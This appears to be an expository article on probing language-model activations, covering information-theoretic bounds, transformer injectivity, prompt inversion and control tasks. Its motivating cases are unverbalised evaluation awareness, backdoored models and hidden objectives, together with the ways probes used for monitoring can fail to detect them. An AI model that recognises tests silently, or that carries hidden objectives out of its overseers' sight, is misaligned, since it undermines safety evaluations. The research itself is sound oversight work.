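# Information-Theoretic Probing and What It Means for a Representation to Be Absent

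## Probes, bits and three meanings of "absent"

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a concept from a neural network's internal activations while the network stays fixed. The method dates from around 2015, when language-processing researchers wanted to know whether their networks tracked properties such as part of speech or sentence length. AI safety researchers now train probes for concepts such as "this is a test".

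Probes often fail, and people take the failure to mean that the model does not represent the property. For example, a team trains a probe for "this is a test", finds that it does no better than chance, and reports that the model does not represent the difference between a test and ordinary use. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) based its method on the premise that if nobody can train a classifier to predict a property of a sentence from its vector, the vector does not encode the property. The paper added a hedge, "not encoded in a useful way", given how people are likely to use the vector. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema wrote in 2018, without the hedge, that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state", a line that Belinkov (2021) quotes in *Probing Classifiers*, his review of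 the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the inference among inappropriate uses of probing.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it treats a prompt as an evaluation, without mentioning evaluation in its written reasoning. The sign gives every prompt a yes/no label. They then measured how well ten linear probes for evaluation awareness, all built on the original model before this training, separate the prompts that lead to the sign from those that do not. They scored each probe by its AUC (or AUROC), the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the best site, just before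 the model starts its reasoning, the best probe reached a median AUC of 0.66 over four benchmarks, and four of the others had medians between 0.45 and 0.56.

Yet the model still produces the sign, and at much the same rate when the researchers resample its answers, so something in its activations must carry the distinction. Someone with only the weaker probes' scores could easily have reported that the distinction was absent. The probes may have failed partly because the sign reflects a different concept from the one they target. It appears on 99.7% of prompts from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but on only 5% of prompts from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, so it follows the look of an exam question more than the suspicion that someone is testing the model's safety. Even an accurate probe for that suspicion would therefore disagree with the sign.

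### Tokens, layers and positions

A language model first cuts its input text, X, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of some thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer every layer adds two updates to the vector at each position in the text. The attention update brings in material from other positions. The update from the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position by itself. If one leaves out some rescaling steps, as Barez and colleagues do, layer ℓ computes

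$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer ℓ and $h'_\ell$ for the running sum once attention has made its contribution.

A representation, R, is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. A model with 40 layers that processes a prompt of 500 tokens computes 20,000 of them, and a probe normally gets one. The choice of layer and position strongly affects how well the probe works. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 35 open models, found that probes that distinguish evaluation from deployment worked best in the early to middle layers, at a median of 46% of the way through the network. Donnelly and colleagues tried eleven extraction points and found that most scores on two of the four benchmarks fell to near chance once the model was some way into its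 reasoning. A probe's failure is therefore evidence only about the layer and position tested.

### How researchers train and test a probe

To fit a probe, a researcher collects texts and gives each one a label Y, such as "evaluation" or "deployment". She runs the texts through the model without changing its weights and records R for each text at a chosen layer and position. She then fits a classifier to predict Y from R on some of the pairs and tests it on the rest, because a classifier can memorise the pairs it was fitted on. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted probes on 200 evaluation prompts and 200 real user conversations, tested them on another 200 texts, and repeated this with ten random seeds. In every model, the probe at the best layer scored above 0.7 AUROC. A control with a random probe suggested that this result did not reflect a generic property of the activations.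 However, benchmark prompts and chat logs differ in many ways besides their purpose, and the score alone does not show which difference the probe detected.

The commonest probe is linear. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant, and turns the result into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$q(y \mid r) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wr + b)$$

For a yes/no concept, a linear probe is a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates and a threshold, which together define a flat boundary with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. Taking the difference between two averages finds such a boundary with even less computation. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) subtracts the average activations over deployment contexts from the average over testing contexts and uses the difference as the probe's direction. It does this for six datasets at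 each of 80 layers, which makes 480 probes, and keeps the best one per dataset. Its baselines are random directions and crude rules such as the length of the prompt.

A multilayer probe puts one or more non-linear steps in between. With one hidden layer it is

$$q(y \mid r) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 r))$$

where g sets negative numbers to zero. The boundary can now bend. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained both kinds to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags a word has, from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model, with almost 40,000 annotated sentences. The linear probe was right on 97.2% of words and the probe with one hidden layer on 97.3%. For that concept the bend gained next to nothing. For others it may decide everything, and *DirectProbe* (2021) contains the warning that linear classifiers may mischaracterise a representation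 whose classes only a non-linear boundary can separate. The optimiser and the random starting point can shift the score as well.

### Uncertainty in bits

Accuracy and AUROC describe how a particular probe performs. To talk about what the representation contains, researchers borrow three quantities from information theory.

Entropy measures how uncertain one is about Y before seeing anything else:

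$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. A yes/no label that is "yes" half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. If it is "yes" nine times in ten, one can guess well without looking, and the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|R) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once one has seen R. The mutual information is the drop from one to the other:

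$$I(Y;R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)$$

This definition presupposes an unlimited reader, one who has the exact probability of every label given every possible vector. No one has those probabilities. What a researcher has is a probe, with its own estimated probabilities q(y|r), and she can compute the probe's cross-entropy, which is the average of −log₂ q(y|r) over examples with their true labels. High confidence in the right label costs little and high confidence in the wrong one costs a lot. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, set out how the two relate. The cross-entropy of a probe equals the true conditional entropy plus a penalty for the distance between the probe's probabilities and the true ones (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and the penalty is never negative. So the cross-entropy can only overstate the remaining uncertainty,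 and

$$I(Y;R) \geq H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid R)$$

where $H_q(Y \mid R)$ is the probe's cross-entropy.

A balanced yes/no label has an entropy of 1 bit. If a probe predicts it with a cross-entropy of 0.4 bits on unseen texts, the probe extracts 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 bits about the label, so the representation holds at least that much. A probe scores about 0.4 bits if, for example, it always assigns 92% probability to its preferred answer and is right 92% of the time. The representation may hold more than the probe extracts. An underconfident probe that assigns 76% to the correct label for every text also has a cross-entropy of about 0.4 bits, but its preferred answer is always right, so the representation determines the label completely and the mutual information is the full 1 bit.

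If the probe fails and answers fifty-fifty on every text, its cross-entropy is 1 bit and the bound becomes I(Y;R) ≥ 0. We learn nothing from this, because mutual information is never negative. A probe's score can only give a lower bound on the information in R. The bound tightens as the probe's probabilities approach the true ones, which is why Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best-performing probe one can find when the goal is to estimate mutual information. They also note that researchers compute the cross-entropy from a finite sample, so the estimate becomes exact only as the sample grows. A bound estimated from a few hundred prompts is still somewhat approximate.

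### What "absent" can mean

"The concept is absent from the representation" can mean three different things. For example, suppose we want to know whether a patient's hospital file contains the information that she is allergic to penicillin.

Information can be absent in the sense that the representation has lost it, so no probe can recover it, however powerful. Formally, I(Y;R) is zero, or at least lower than the information about Y in the text itself. In a model that writes from left to right, attention takes in only earlier positions, so the vector for the first word of a prompt carries no information about what follows beyond what that word makes likely. Averaging word vectors also loses information, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same average. Adi and colleagues studied such averages and found that a probe could still tell which of two words came first in 70% of cases,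 against 50% for guessing. They suggest this is partly because some words tend to come before others in natural language, so the words themselves reveal some of their order. Probes also put sentences in the right one of eight length bands 45% to 65% of the time, against 20% for always guessing the most common band. Adi and colleagues had expected the averages to hold no information about length. It probably came from the size of the vector, which shrinks as more words are averaged. Because intuition is a poor guide to what is missing, proofs about how much of its input a layer keeps bear directly on claims of this kind.

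"Absent" can also mean that a particular reader cannot extract the information, as when a page is in the file but written in Finnish and the nurse on duty reads only English. A claim of this kind is incomplete until it names the reader. Suppose that a model encodes Y in two coordinates of R, each independently equal to +1 or −1 with even odds, and that Y is "yes" when the two agree and "no" when they differ. The mutual information between R and Y is 1 bit, the maximum possible. But the linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives each answer a probability of 50% on every text, because neither coordinate alone helps predict Y and a weighted sum cannot express whether the two agree. A small multilayer probe gets every case right. Usable information makes such claims exact by including the reader's limits in its definition. The ten probes in the section-sign experiment also belong here,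 because their scores describe linear readers that researchers had fitted on a different version of the model.

Information about Y can also be present and easy to read in a model's representation, but unused by the later layers when they compute the output. A probe's score doesn't show whether this is the case, as Belinkov points out, because researchers train the probe separately from the model and without reference to the model's own task. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never uses. Evidence on evaluation awareness shows how hard it is to establish that information is unused. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, linear probes separated evaluation from deployment well, but adding the same direction to the activations at a single layer barely changed behaviour in the three models reported, by at most 0.017 in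 AUC. That might mean that the models make little use of the signal, but the researchers take it as a sign that an intervention has to be strong and spread over several layers before it takes effect.

Information can be missing from a representation R, a probe can fail to extract it, or later layers can fail to use it, and these three kinds of absence can occur in nearly every combination. Later layers can use information that a linear probe fails to extract from R, and they can ignore information that a probe extracts. Only the first kind implies the others: if the information is missing from R, no probe can extract it from R and no later layer can obtain it from R. The model can still get the same fact from another position in the text.

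### Why safety arguments want absence

Safety tests are a major reason researchers want to make absence claims about AI models. A test is good evidence about deployment only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use, and researchers have found models that can tell the two apart well above chance. The usual check is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Donnelly and colleagues cite a case where that check gives an ambiguous result. When the UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, the model identified 45.5% of evaluations, against 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Yet the rate at which the model mentioned evaluation unprompted fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. A falling rate could mean that the model recognizes tests less often, or that it still recognizes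 them but no longer mentions it in the text. To rule out the second possibility, an evaluator needs to show that the recognition is absent from the model's internals, and a probe is the obvious tool.

Other safety arguments also rest on a claim of absence. A developer who has removed dangerous knowledge from a model wants to show that it is gone, and an auditor wants to show that a model has no hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. Probes have had at least one striking success in detecting behaviour caused by a hidden trigger. Barez and colleagues describe 2024 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a simple linear detector picked out the triggered behaviour of a deliberately backdoored model with an AUROC above 99%, though it was fitted on data containing neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Barez and colleagues defend probes for this kind of detection, where a hit is useful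 whatever the mechanism behind it, but they consider it inappropriate to evaluate a model's alignment or safety from probing results.

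## Why a layer almost never lacks the information

The strongest claim of absence is that a representation has lost the information, so that no reader could recover the concept from it. A probe cannot establish this, because its cross-entropy exceeds the true conditional entropy by an unknown penalty. Call the penalty D. It is the average of log₂(p/q), where p is the true probability of the label that occurs and q is the probe's estimate. It is never negative, because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, and q/p averages to at most 1. With D written out, the lower bound on the mutual information becomes an equation:

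$$I(Y;R) = \left[H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid R)\right] + D$$

The part in square brackets is the lower bound from Pimentel and colleagues, which a researcher can measure. When a probe fails, the bracket is zero and I(Y;R) equals D, which can be anything from zero to H(Y). Trying more probes can raise the lower bound but never gives an upper bound, which has to come from reasoning about how the model computes R.

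### The data-processing inequality

A language model sees the text and nothing else about the label, so any connection between Y and R runs through X. Probability theorists write this as a chain, Y → X → R. For any such chain the data-processing inequality holds, which *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) uses as a lemma in a proof about how much a model can remember:

$$I(Y;R) \leq I(Y;X)$$

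The proof takes two lines. Ask how much the text and the representation together reveal about the label, and count it in two orders:

$$I(Y;X,R) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;R \mid X) = I(Y;R) + I(Y;X \mid R)$$

Someone who already has the text can compute R by running the model, so R adds nothing and I(Y;R|X) is zero. That leaves

$$I(Y;X) = I(Y;R) + I(Y;X \mid R)$$

The last term is the information the layer has lost, which is what the text would still reveal about Y to someone who already has R. It cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. With averaged word vectors, suppose the text is equally likely to be "dog bites man" or "man bites dog", and Y records who does the biting. The text carries 1 bit about Y and the average carries none, so the loss is 1 bit.

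A layer can never hold more information about a concept than the text does. It can hold less only if different texts produce the same vector.

### When different texts get different vectors

Suppose they never do. The map from texts to representations is then injective, and some function $g^{-1}$ takes every vector back to the text it came from. Apply the data-processing inequality once to the model, which computes R from X, and once more to $g^{-1}$, which computes X from R:

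$$I(Y;X) \geq I(Y;R) \geq I(Y;g^{-1}(R)) = I(Y;X)$$

The chain of inequalities starts and ends with the same quantity, so every step must be an equality, and I(Y;R) = I(Y;X). The layer therefore contains exactly as much information about the label as the text does, whatever the label is. Pimentel and colleagues proved this for BERT, a 2018 model that reads a sentence in both directions at once. Their proof assumes that every word in every sentence gets its own vector.

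The theorem shows only that $g^{-1}$ exists. In the worst case, it is a lookup table with one row for every possible text. For GPT-2, whose vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, the table would need roughly 10⁹⁴ rows just to cover prompts of 20 tokens. The definition of mutual information allows a reader with unlimited computation, which could use such a table, but every actual probe has limited computation.

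This makes mutual information a very weak test of a representation. The digits of a number determine whether it is prime, so a prompt containing the number carries all the information about its primality, and so does any injective representation of the prompt. That includes the representations in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Even a table that assigned each sentence a random real-valued vector would preserve all the information, since two such vectors coincide with probability zero. Researchers usually want to know whether the model has already partly extracted the property. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that probing with perfect probes gives insight into the language but none into the representations, and they recommended that the field work on making "ease of extraction" precise.

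### A result that the theory rules out

Pimentel and colleagues also showed how far a real probe can fall short of the theoretical reader. They started from a baseline that they call a control function, which is any function c applied to the representation. (It is their alternative to the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang, whose design they dispute.) Their function works out which word a BERT vector belongs to, forgets the sentence around it, and returns a fixed vector for that word, either from fastText, a method that gives each word a single vector whatever its context, or from a "one-hot" code that merely identifies the word. The gain is the information that context adds:

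$$\mathcal{G} = I(Y;R) - I(Y;c(R)) = H(Y \mid c(R)) - H(Y \mid R)$$

Because c only processes R, the data-processing inequality makes the gain zero or more.

They estimated it for part-of-speech tags in eleven languages, using the multilingual version of BERT. For each estimate they trained 50 multilayer probes with random depth, width and dropout, kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data, and used its cross-entropy on test data to estimate the remaining uncertainty. The results for the extremes, and for Basque and English, which fall between them, are below in bits, with the gain also given as a share of the tags' entropy.

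| Language | Entropy of the tags | Uncertainty left after BERT | Uncertainty left after fastText | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 (8.8%) |
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 (4.4%) |
| Basque | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 (−2.0%) |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 (−4.2%) |

The estimate was negative in six of the eleven languages, including Turkish, Finnish, Indonesian, Tamil and, by a small margin, Telugu. Taken literally, the Turkish figure means that BERT's vector for a word in a sentence contains less information about its part of speech than the word alone does, which the data-processing inequality rules out.

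Each measured uncertainty is the true one plus D, the shortfall of the probe that produced it. The estimated gain therefore equals the true gain, plus the fastText probe's shortfall, minus the BERT probe's. The true gain and the fastText probe's shortfall cannot be negative, so an estimate of −0.13 means the BERT probe's shortfall is at least 0.13 bits, apart from sampling error in the roughly 10,000 test words. It is rarely possible to put a number on what a probe missed. The BERT probe fell short even though the researchers had nearly 38,000 labelled Turkish words and searched over 50 probes, far more than a typical safety probe gets. The smaller deficits are weaker evidence. Telugu's is close to zero and rests on 721 test words.

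Their one-hot baseline shows the same thing. A one-hot code identifies the word exactly, so no other fixed vector for the word can carry more information. Yet in all eleven languages the probe on one-hot codes left more uncertainty than the probe on fastText vectors, 0.88 bits against 0.23 in Turkish. The one-hot probe has to learn each word separately and cannot use what it learned for words missing from its training data.

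The result was less paradoxical on a harder task, labeling the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object. BERT's estimated gain over fastText was positive in every language, but it reached only 12.2% in English and was below 5% in five languages.

### Why two prompts almost never share a vector

The equality theorem assumes that no two texts have the same vector. Pimentel and colleagues supported this assumption by arguing that a coincidence is vanishingly unlikely, because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many real-valued vectors. Their argument shows that every sentence could have its own vector, but not that a transformer assigns vectors this way. Several parts of a transformer look as though they should merge inputs. Layer normalisation, for instance, rescales each vector and so discards its original length.

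A proof arrived five years later. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, considered decoder-only transformers, the kind that write from left to right, and the vector at the last token of the prompt. They fixed two different prompts, s and s′, and treated the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights θ:

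$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

The prompts collide exactly where h is zero. Every operation in the network is real-analytic, which means that near any point it equals a convergent power series, as polynomials and exponentials do. Combinations of real-analytic functions are also real-analytic, so h is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, a polynomial in one variable that isn't zero everywhere has finitely many roots, so a number drawn from a bell curve has zero probability of being one of them.

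To show that h is not zero everywhere, it is enough to find one setting of the weights where h is above zero. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, some weights make the last vector just the token's embedding plus a code for its position, which separates the prompts. Otherwise they differ at an earlier position, and an attention head can be set so that the last position looks almost entirely there and copies the token. So h is not identically zero, and randomly drawn weights make these two prompts collide with probability zero. A model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length has finitely many pairs of prompts, and a union of finitely many sets with zero volume also has zero volume. Hence, with probability one, no two prompts collide.

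Nikolaou and colleagues showed that a step of gradient descent is a real-analytic map that cannot send a region with positive volume into a set with zero volume. The weights therefore avoid the bad set after any finite number of training steps, whichever examples each step uses.

The assumptions are mild for textbook transformers but exclude some real practice. The starting weights must come from a continuous distribution, step sizes must lie between 0 and 1, activation functions must be smooth, and arithmetic must use exact real numbers. Someone can also build a collision by hand, for example by giving two words in the vocabulary identical embeddings. In a follow-up, *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) points out that clipped gradients and low-precision training fall outside the guarantee, and that networks with the ReLU activation, which sets negative numbers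 to zero, fall slightly outside it. Strictly speaking, weights trained on a real computer always lie on a finite grid, where "probability zero" has no direct meaning.

Von Strauss also extends the argument to the last-token vector at each layer separately, which is what a probe usually reads. At every layer, either some pair of prompts has the same vector for all possible weights, or almost no weights give any two prompts the same vector. The first case occurs before the first attention layer, where the last-token vector depends only on the last token and its position. "The test is over" and "The exam is over" therefore have the same vector at that point, provided that each word is one token.

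Nikolaou and colleagues searched for collisions in six models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large web and text collections and Python code, extracted the last-token vectors at each layer, and compared all of the roughly 5 billion pairs of prompts. No pair in any model came closer than their collision threshold of 10⁻⁶. In Llama-3.1-8B the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 at the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model and again no collisions. Both searches cover a tiny part of the space of prompts, since Gemma 3 1B has more than 34 billion pairs even among single-token prompts, and the first search sampled ordinary text. They are still good evidence for the kind of prompts on which people train probes.

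### Recovering the prompt from the activations

The proof leads to an algorithm, SIPIT, which rebuilds the prompt from a layer's vectors one token at a time. Because a position can't attend to later ones, the first vector depends only on the first token. SIPIT runs candidate tokens through the model until it finds the one whose vector matches, then uses the tokens it has recovered to find the next one in the same way. In the worst case it tries every vocabulary entry at each position, but it uses gradients to guess which candidates to try first.

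SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, in a mean time of 28 seconds. Each prompt was 20 tokens long, and 90 were meaningful sentences while the other 10 were random tokens. Trying candidates in random order also recovered every token but took over an hour. An earlier method that uses approximate search to find prompts recovered nothing. The paper concludes that "if probes or inversion methods fail, it is not because the information is missing."

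The SIPIT algorithm needs the model's weights and the vectors at every position, whereas a probe commonly reads the vector at only one. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the last vector alone determines the prompt, but they leave an efficient way of recovering the prompt from that vector to future work. In the usual probing set-up, then, the information is provably present in exact arithmetic, but nobody has shown how to extract all of it efficiently.

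Even with every position available, the success of an inversion depends heavily on the method. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) inverted the last layer of GPT-2 Small for 10-token prompts by optimising a continuous stand-in for each token and converting it to a real token only at the end. They recovered 35% of web-text prompts exactly with a fast setting, 66.9% with more optimisation steps and 2,000 candidate tokens checked per position, and 97.5% with still more steps and 10,000 candidates. SIPIT, which tests real tokens throughout, recovered all of the first 100 of these prompts and was more than 25 times as fast. Of the 542 errors in the intermediate setting, 417 fell on tokens that begin a new word, mostly very common ones such as "the" and "of", whose embeddings lie close together. Names, digits and technical terms were recovered almost perfectly.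 The vectors were the same in every run, so someone who had tried only the fast setting might have wrongly concluded that two thirds of the prompts were not recoverable.

Information can also be present in a model's outputs but hard to recover. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extended the injectivity result to the probabilities that a model assigns to its output. The researchers used a hidden system prompt to tell a model to love cats, or another animal, and had it write sequences of numbers. In theory, with enough data, the true prompt fits those numbers better than any other. In 20 attempts each, seven common prompt-search methods never recovered a prompt that named the animal, an eighth did so 7 times, and the researchers' own method did so 18 times.

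### Rounding and long prompts

Real models store numbers with limited precision, and rounding can make vectors equal that are distinct in theory. How much rounding a layer tolerates depends on its margin m, the smallest distance between the vectors of any two prompts in a given set. If each vector moves by less than m/2, no two can become equal. If each can move by m/2, the closest pair may meet at their midpoint. Von Strauss proved that m/2 is the exact limit. Rounding each of d coordinates to a grid with step δ moves a vector by at most √d·δ/2, so a step smaller than m/√d cannot make two vectors equal.

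He tested this on prompts drawn from 100,000 texts by rounding the last-token vectors of Llama and Qwen models after the models had computed them. He found no collisions at the original precision or at 8 bits per coordinate. At 4 bits, which leaves at most 16 levels per coordinate, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers, where the safety condition fails. His rounding is coarser than necessary because the largest activation in a layer sets the rounding step for every coordinate, and he notes that a more careful scheme could reduce the distortion.

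Rounding the weights has a different effect. Nikolaou and colleagues compressed the weights of three models to 4 bits and found no collisions, and the smallest distances between representations at the last layer grew. A network with rounded weights still computes finely graded activations, so for probing a compressed model, the precision of the activations is what matters, including the precision at which they are saved to disk.

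Prompt length matters as well. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, start from the premise that a transformer cannot distinguish inputs that fall in the same small cube of side ε. If all vectors lie within radius r, the number of inputs of m vectors that it can tell apart is at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

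For a single vector, m is 1 and the limit is fixed. The number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length, so at some length two prompts must share a vector. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* gives the limit in bits: a state of B bits can hold at most B/log₂V independent symbols from a vocabulary of size V. In Llama-3.1-8B the vector has 4,096 coordinates, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each, and a random token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 carries about 17 bits. One vector can therefore specify fewer than 3,900 random tokens, but the model accepts prompts many times longer. The injectivity theorem escapes this limit because it applies to real numbers, which have infinite precision.

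Collisions matter less for a probe than they may seem to. Ordinary text is much more predictable than random tokens, so it takes far fewer bits to encode. More importantly, a collision destroys information about Y only if the merged prompts have different labels. A probe that detects evaluations loses nothing if two long chat logs collide and both are ordinary use. The risk is greatest for labels that depend on a small detail in a long text. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transformers need glasses!* that certain distinct sequences give last-token vectors that are arbitrarily close, and that low-precision arithmetic makes this worse, until the model cannot respond to them differently. They link this to errors in counting and copying. Meyer and colleagues describe the cases studied as highly synthetic, such as sequences that alternate between two symbols.

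Von Strauss measured a milder version of the effect in natural text. For pairs of prompts, he divided the distance between the last-token vectors by the number of tokens in which the prompts differ, and looked at the lowest 1% of these ratios. They tended to fall as prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens, especially in the larger models, but no prompts collided. If a label depends on one word of a long prompt, that word may therefore change the vector only slightly. The difference is still information in the formal sense, but a probe trained on a few hundred examples may well miss it.

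### Where the information really is missing

Apart from coarse rounding, a representation lacks information about the concept in a few situations, and in each one the reason is clear before anyone trains a probe.

When a layer does lack the information, the most common reason is that the probe reads it too early, before the tokens that determine the label. For example, if a prompt opens with a standard system message, a probe at the end of that message cannot detect that the user's question comes from a benchmark, unless the message itself contains evidence of this. Moving the probe to the last token of the prompt fixes the problem.

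Random sampling creates a similar limit. A model's output depends on its activations and on random draws that are independent of everything computed before them. Let Y be whether the model's answer to a prompt will contain a lie, and suppose that it lies in 90% of samples. Even a probe with unlimited capacity, reading the activations at the end of that prompt, has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Y, because the answer has not been sampled yet. Once the model has written the answer, the sampled tokens are part of the text, and activations at later positions can reflect them.

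Some labels can't be determined from the text. If an evaluator replays a real user's conversation word for word as a test, the label "test" or "real use" depends on who sent the text and why. When each conversation appears equally often as a test and as real use, the text carries no information about the label, and by the data-processing inequality, neither does any layer. A probe should then perform at chance, and that result doesn't measure how well the model recognises tests whose text differs from real use.

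Researchers can also lose information between the model and the probe. Averaging word vectors does this, though averaging vectors from deeper layers usually loses less, since attention has already mixed order and context into each of them. Projecting vectors onto a few directions can also lose information in practice, although in exact arithmetic even a projection onto a single random direction keeps any finite set of distinct vectors distinct. The projection shrinks the distances between vectors, and noise or rounding can then hide the differences that matter. Keeping only the 50 directions with the most variation may, in practice, discard a concept that varies along a direction with less variation.

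### Properties that never vary

One more case deserves separate treatment because safety researchers care about it so much. Suppose that an auditor wants to know whether a model has a hidden objective, and sets Y to "yes" if it does. She collects activations from the model on 10,000 prompts. The label is a fact about the model, so it is the same for every prompt. If it is "yes", its probability is 1 and its entropy is

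$$H(Y) = -1 \cdot \log_2 1 = 0$$

Mutual information is never negative and never exceeds the entropy of the label. The label here is the same for every input, so its entropy is zero and I(Y;R) = 0 at every layer and position, even if the objective shapes every activation in the network. A classifier that always answers "yes" scores perfectly on this model, and one that always answers "no" scores zero, whatever the activations are. No probe trained and tested on this model alone can measure the property.

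A probe can address the question only if the label varies. The auditor can ask about something that changes from prompt to prompt, such as whether the model is acting on the objective in this particular answer. She then needs examples of both kinds with trustworthy labels, which are hard to get when the objective is hidden. Alternatively, she can train some copies of the model with the objective and some without, and fit one probe to the activations of all of them. With only one copy of each kind, she has just two independent examples of the label, however many prompts she runs, and any difference between the two models, including an accident of training, will predict the label perfectly.

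## Control tasks and selectivity

If a layer keeps nearly everything in the text, a successful probe is as hard to interpret as a failed one. Given enough training data, a flexible probe can learn to compute from R almost any label that a person could work out from the sentence. Hewitt and Liang therefore asked whether a high score means that the representation encodes the concept or that the probe learned the task. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a Stanford NLP Group blog post about their work, points out by analogy that a neural network can learn to classify a camera's pictures without the camera having learned to classify images.

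The concern behind control tasks is that a probe can use word identity as a shortcut, because the vector for a word usually reveals which word it is. Suppose a layer separates nouns from other words but does not separate verbs from adjectives. A probe can still identify each word from its vector and memorise during training that "arrive" is a verb and "green" an adjective. It then scores well at telling verbs from adjectives, even though the layer does not separate them.

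### Building a control task

A control task measures how far a probe can get by memorising. Hewitt and Liang built one for part-of-speech tagging in four steps.

1. Take the label set of the real task, in this case 45 part-of-speech tags.
2. For each word type (the word in the abstract, as opposed to its individual occurrences), draw one tag at random, with each tag about as likely as it is in the real data.
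3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. If "run" draws "adverb", it is an adverb both in "a long run" and in "they run".
4. Train the same kind of probe on these labels, with the same vectors and settings, and test it on sentences it has not seen.

The tags in a control task are random, so the language model cannot have learned them. But each word keeps its tag, so the probe can learn the task by recognising each word and memorising its tag. It cannot learn the tags of words missing from its training data. The best possible score is therefore the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus whatever guessing achieves on the rest.

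Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang also studied dependency edge prediction, where the probe must identify the word that governs each word in a sentence. In "the dog barked", "barked" governs "dog". Because the label is a position in the sentence, the control task randomly assigns each word type a rule instead of a tag. The rule links every occurrence of the word to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word.

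### Results on ELMo

The main experiments used the first contextual layer of ELMo. For pairs of words, the bilinear probe below is the counterpart of the linear probe, and it combines the two words' vectors through a single weight matrix. All figures are percentages or differences between percentages.

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
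| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

Even the linear probe reproduced random tags for 71.2% of words. Adding a hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on real part-of-speech tags and 21.6 points on random ones, so the gain on real tags may well come from memorising. On dependency edges, the probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random rules than on English grammar.

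The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The probe with a hidden layer was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", but it often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the correct tag is singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it relied on the final "-s" combined with the signs of a proper noun.

Hewitt and Liang then tried to make the probes more selective. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 cut the control accuracy for part of speech from 92.8% to 80.6%, while the real accuracy fell only to 97.2%, so selectivity rose to 16.6. Limiting the linear probe's matrix to rank 10, which reduces each vector to ten numbers, raised its selectivity to 33.0 and lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points. For dependency edges, a penalty on large weights raised the selectivity of the one-hidden-layer probe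 from −0.7 to 6.2 but lowered its real accuracy from 92.3% to 90.5%. Training on fewer sentences helped with part of speech but sharply lowered accuracy on dependency edges.

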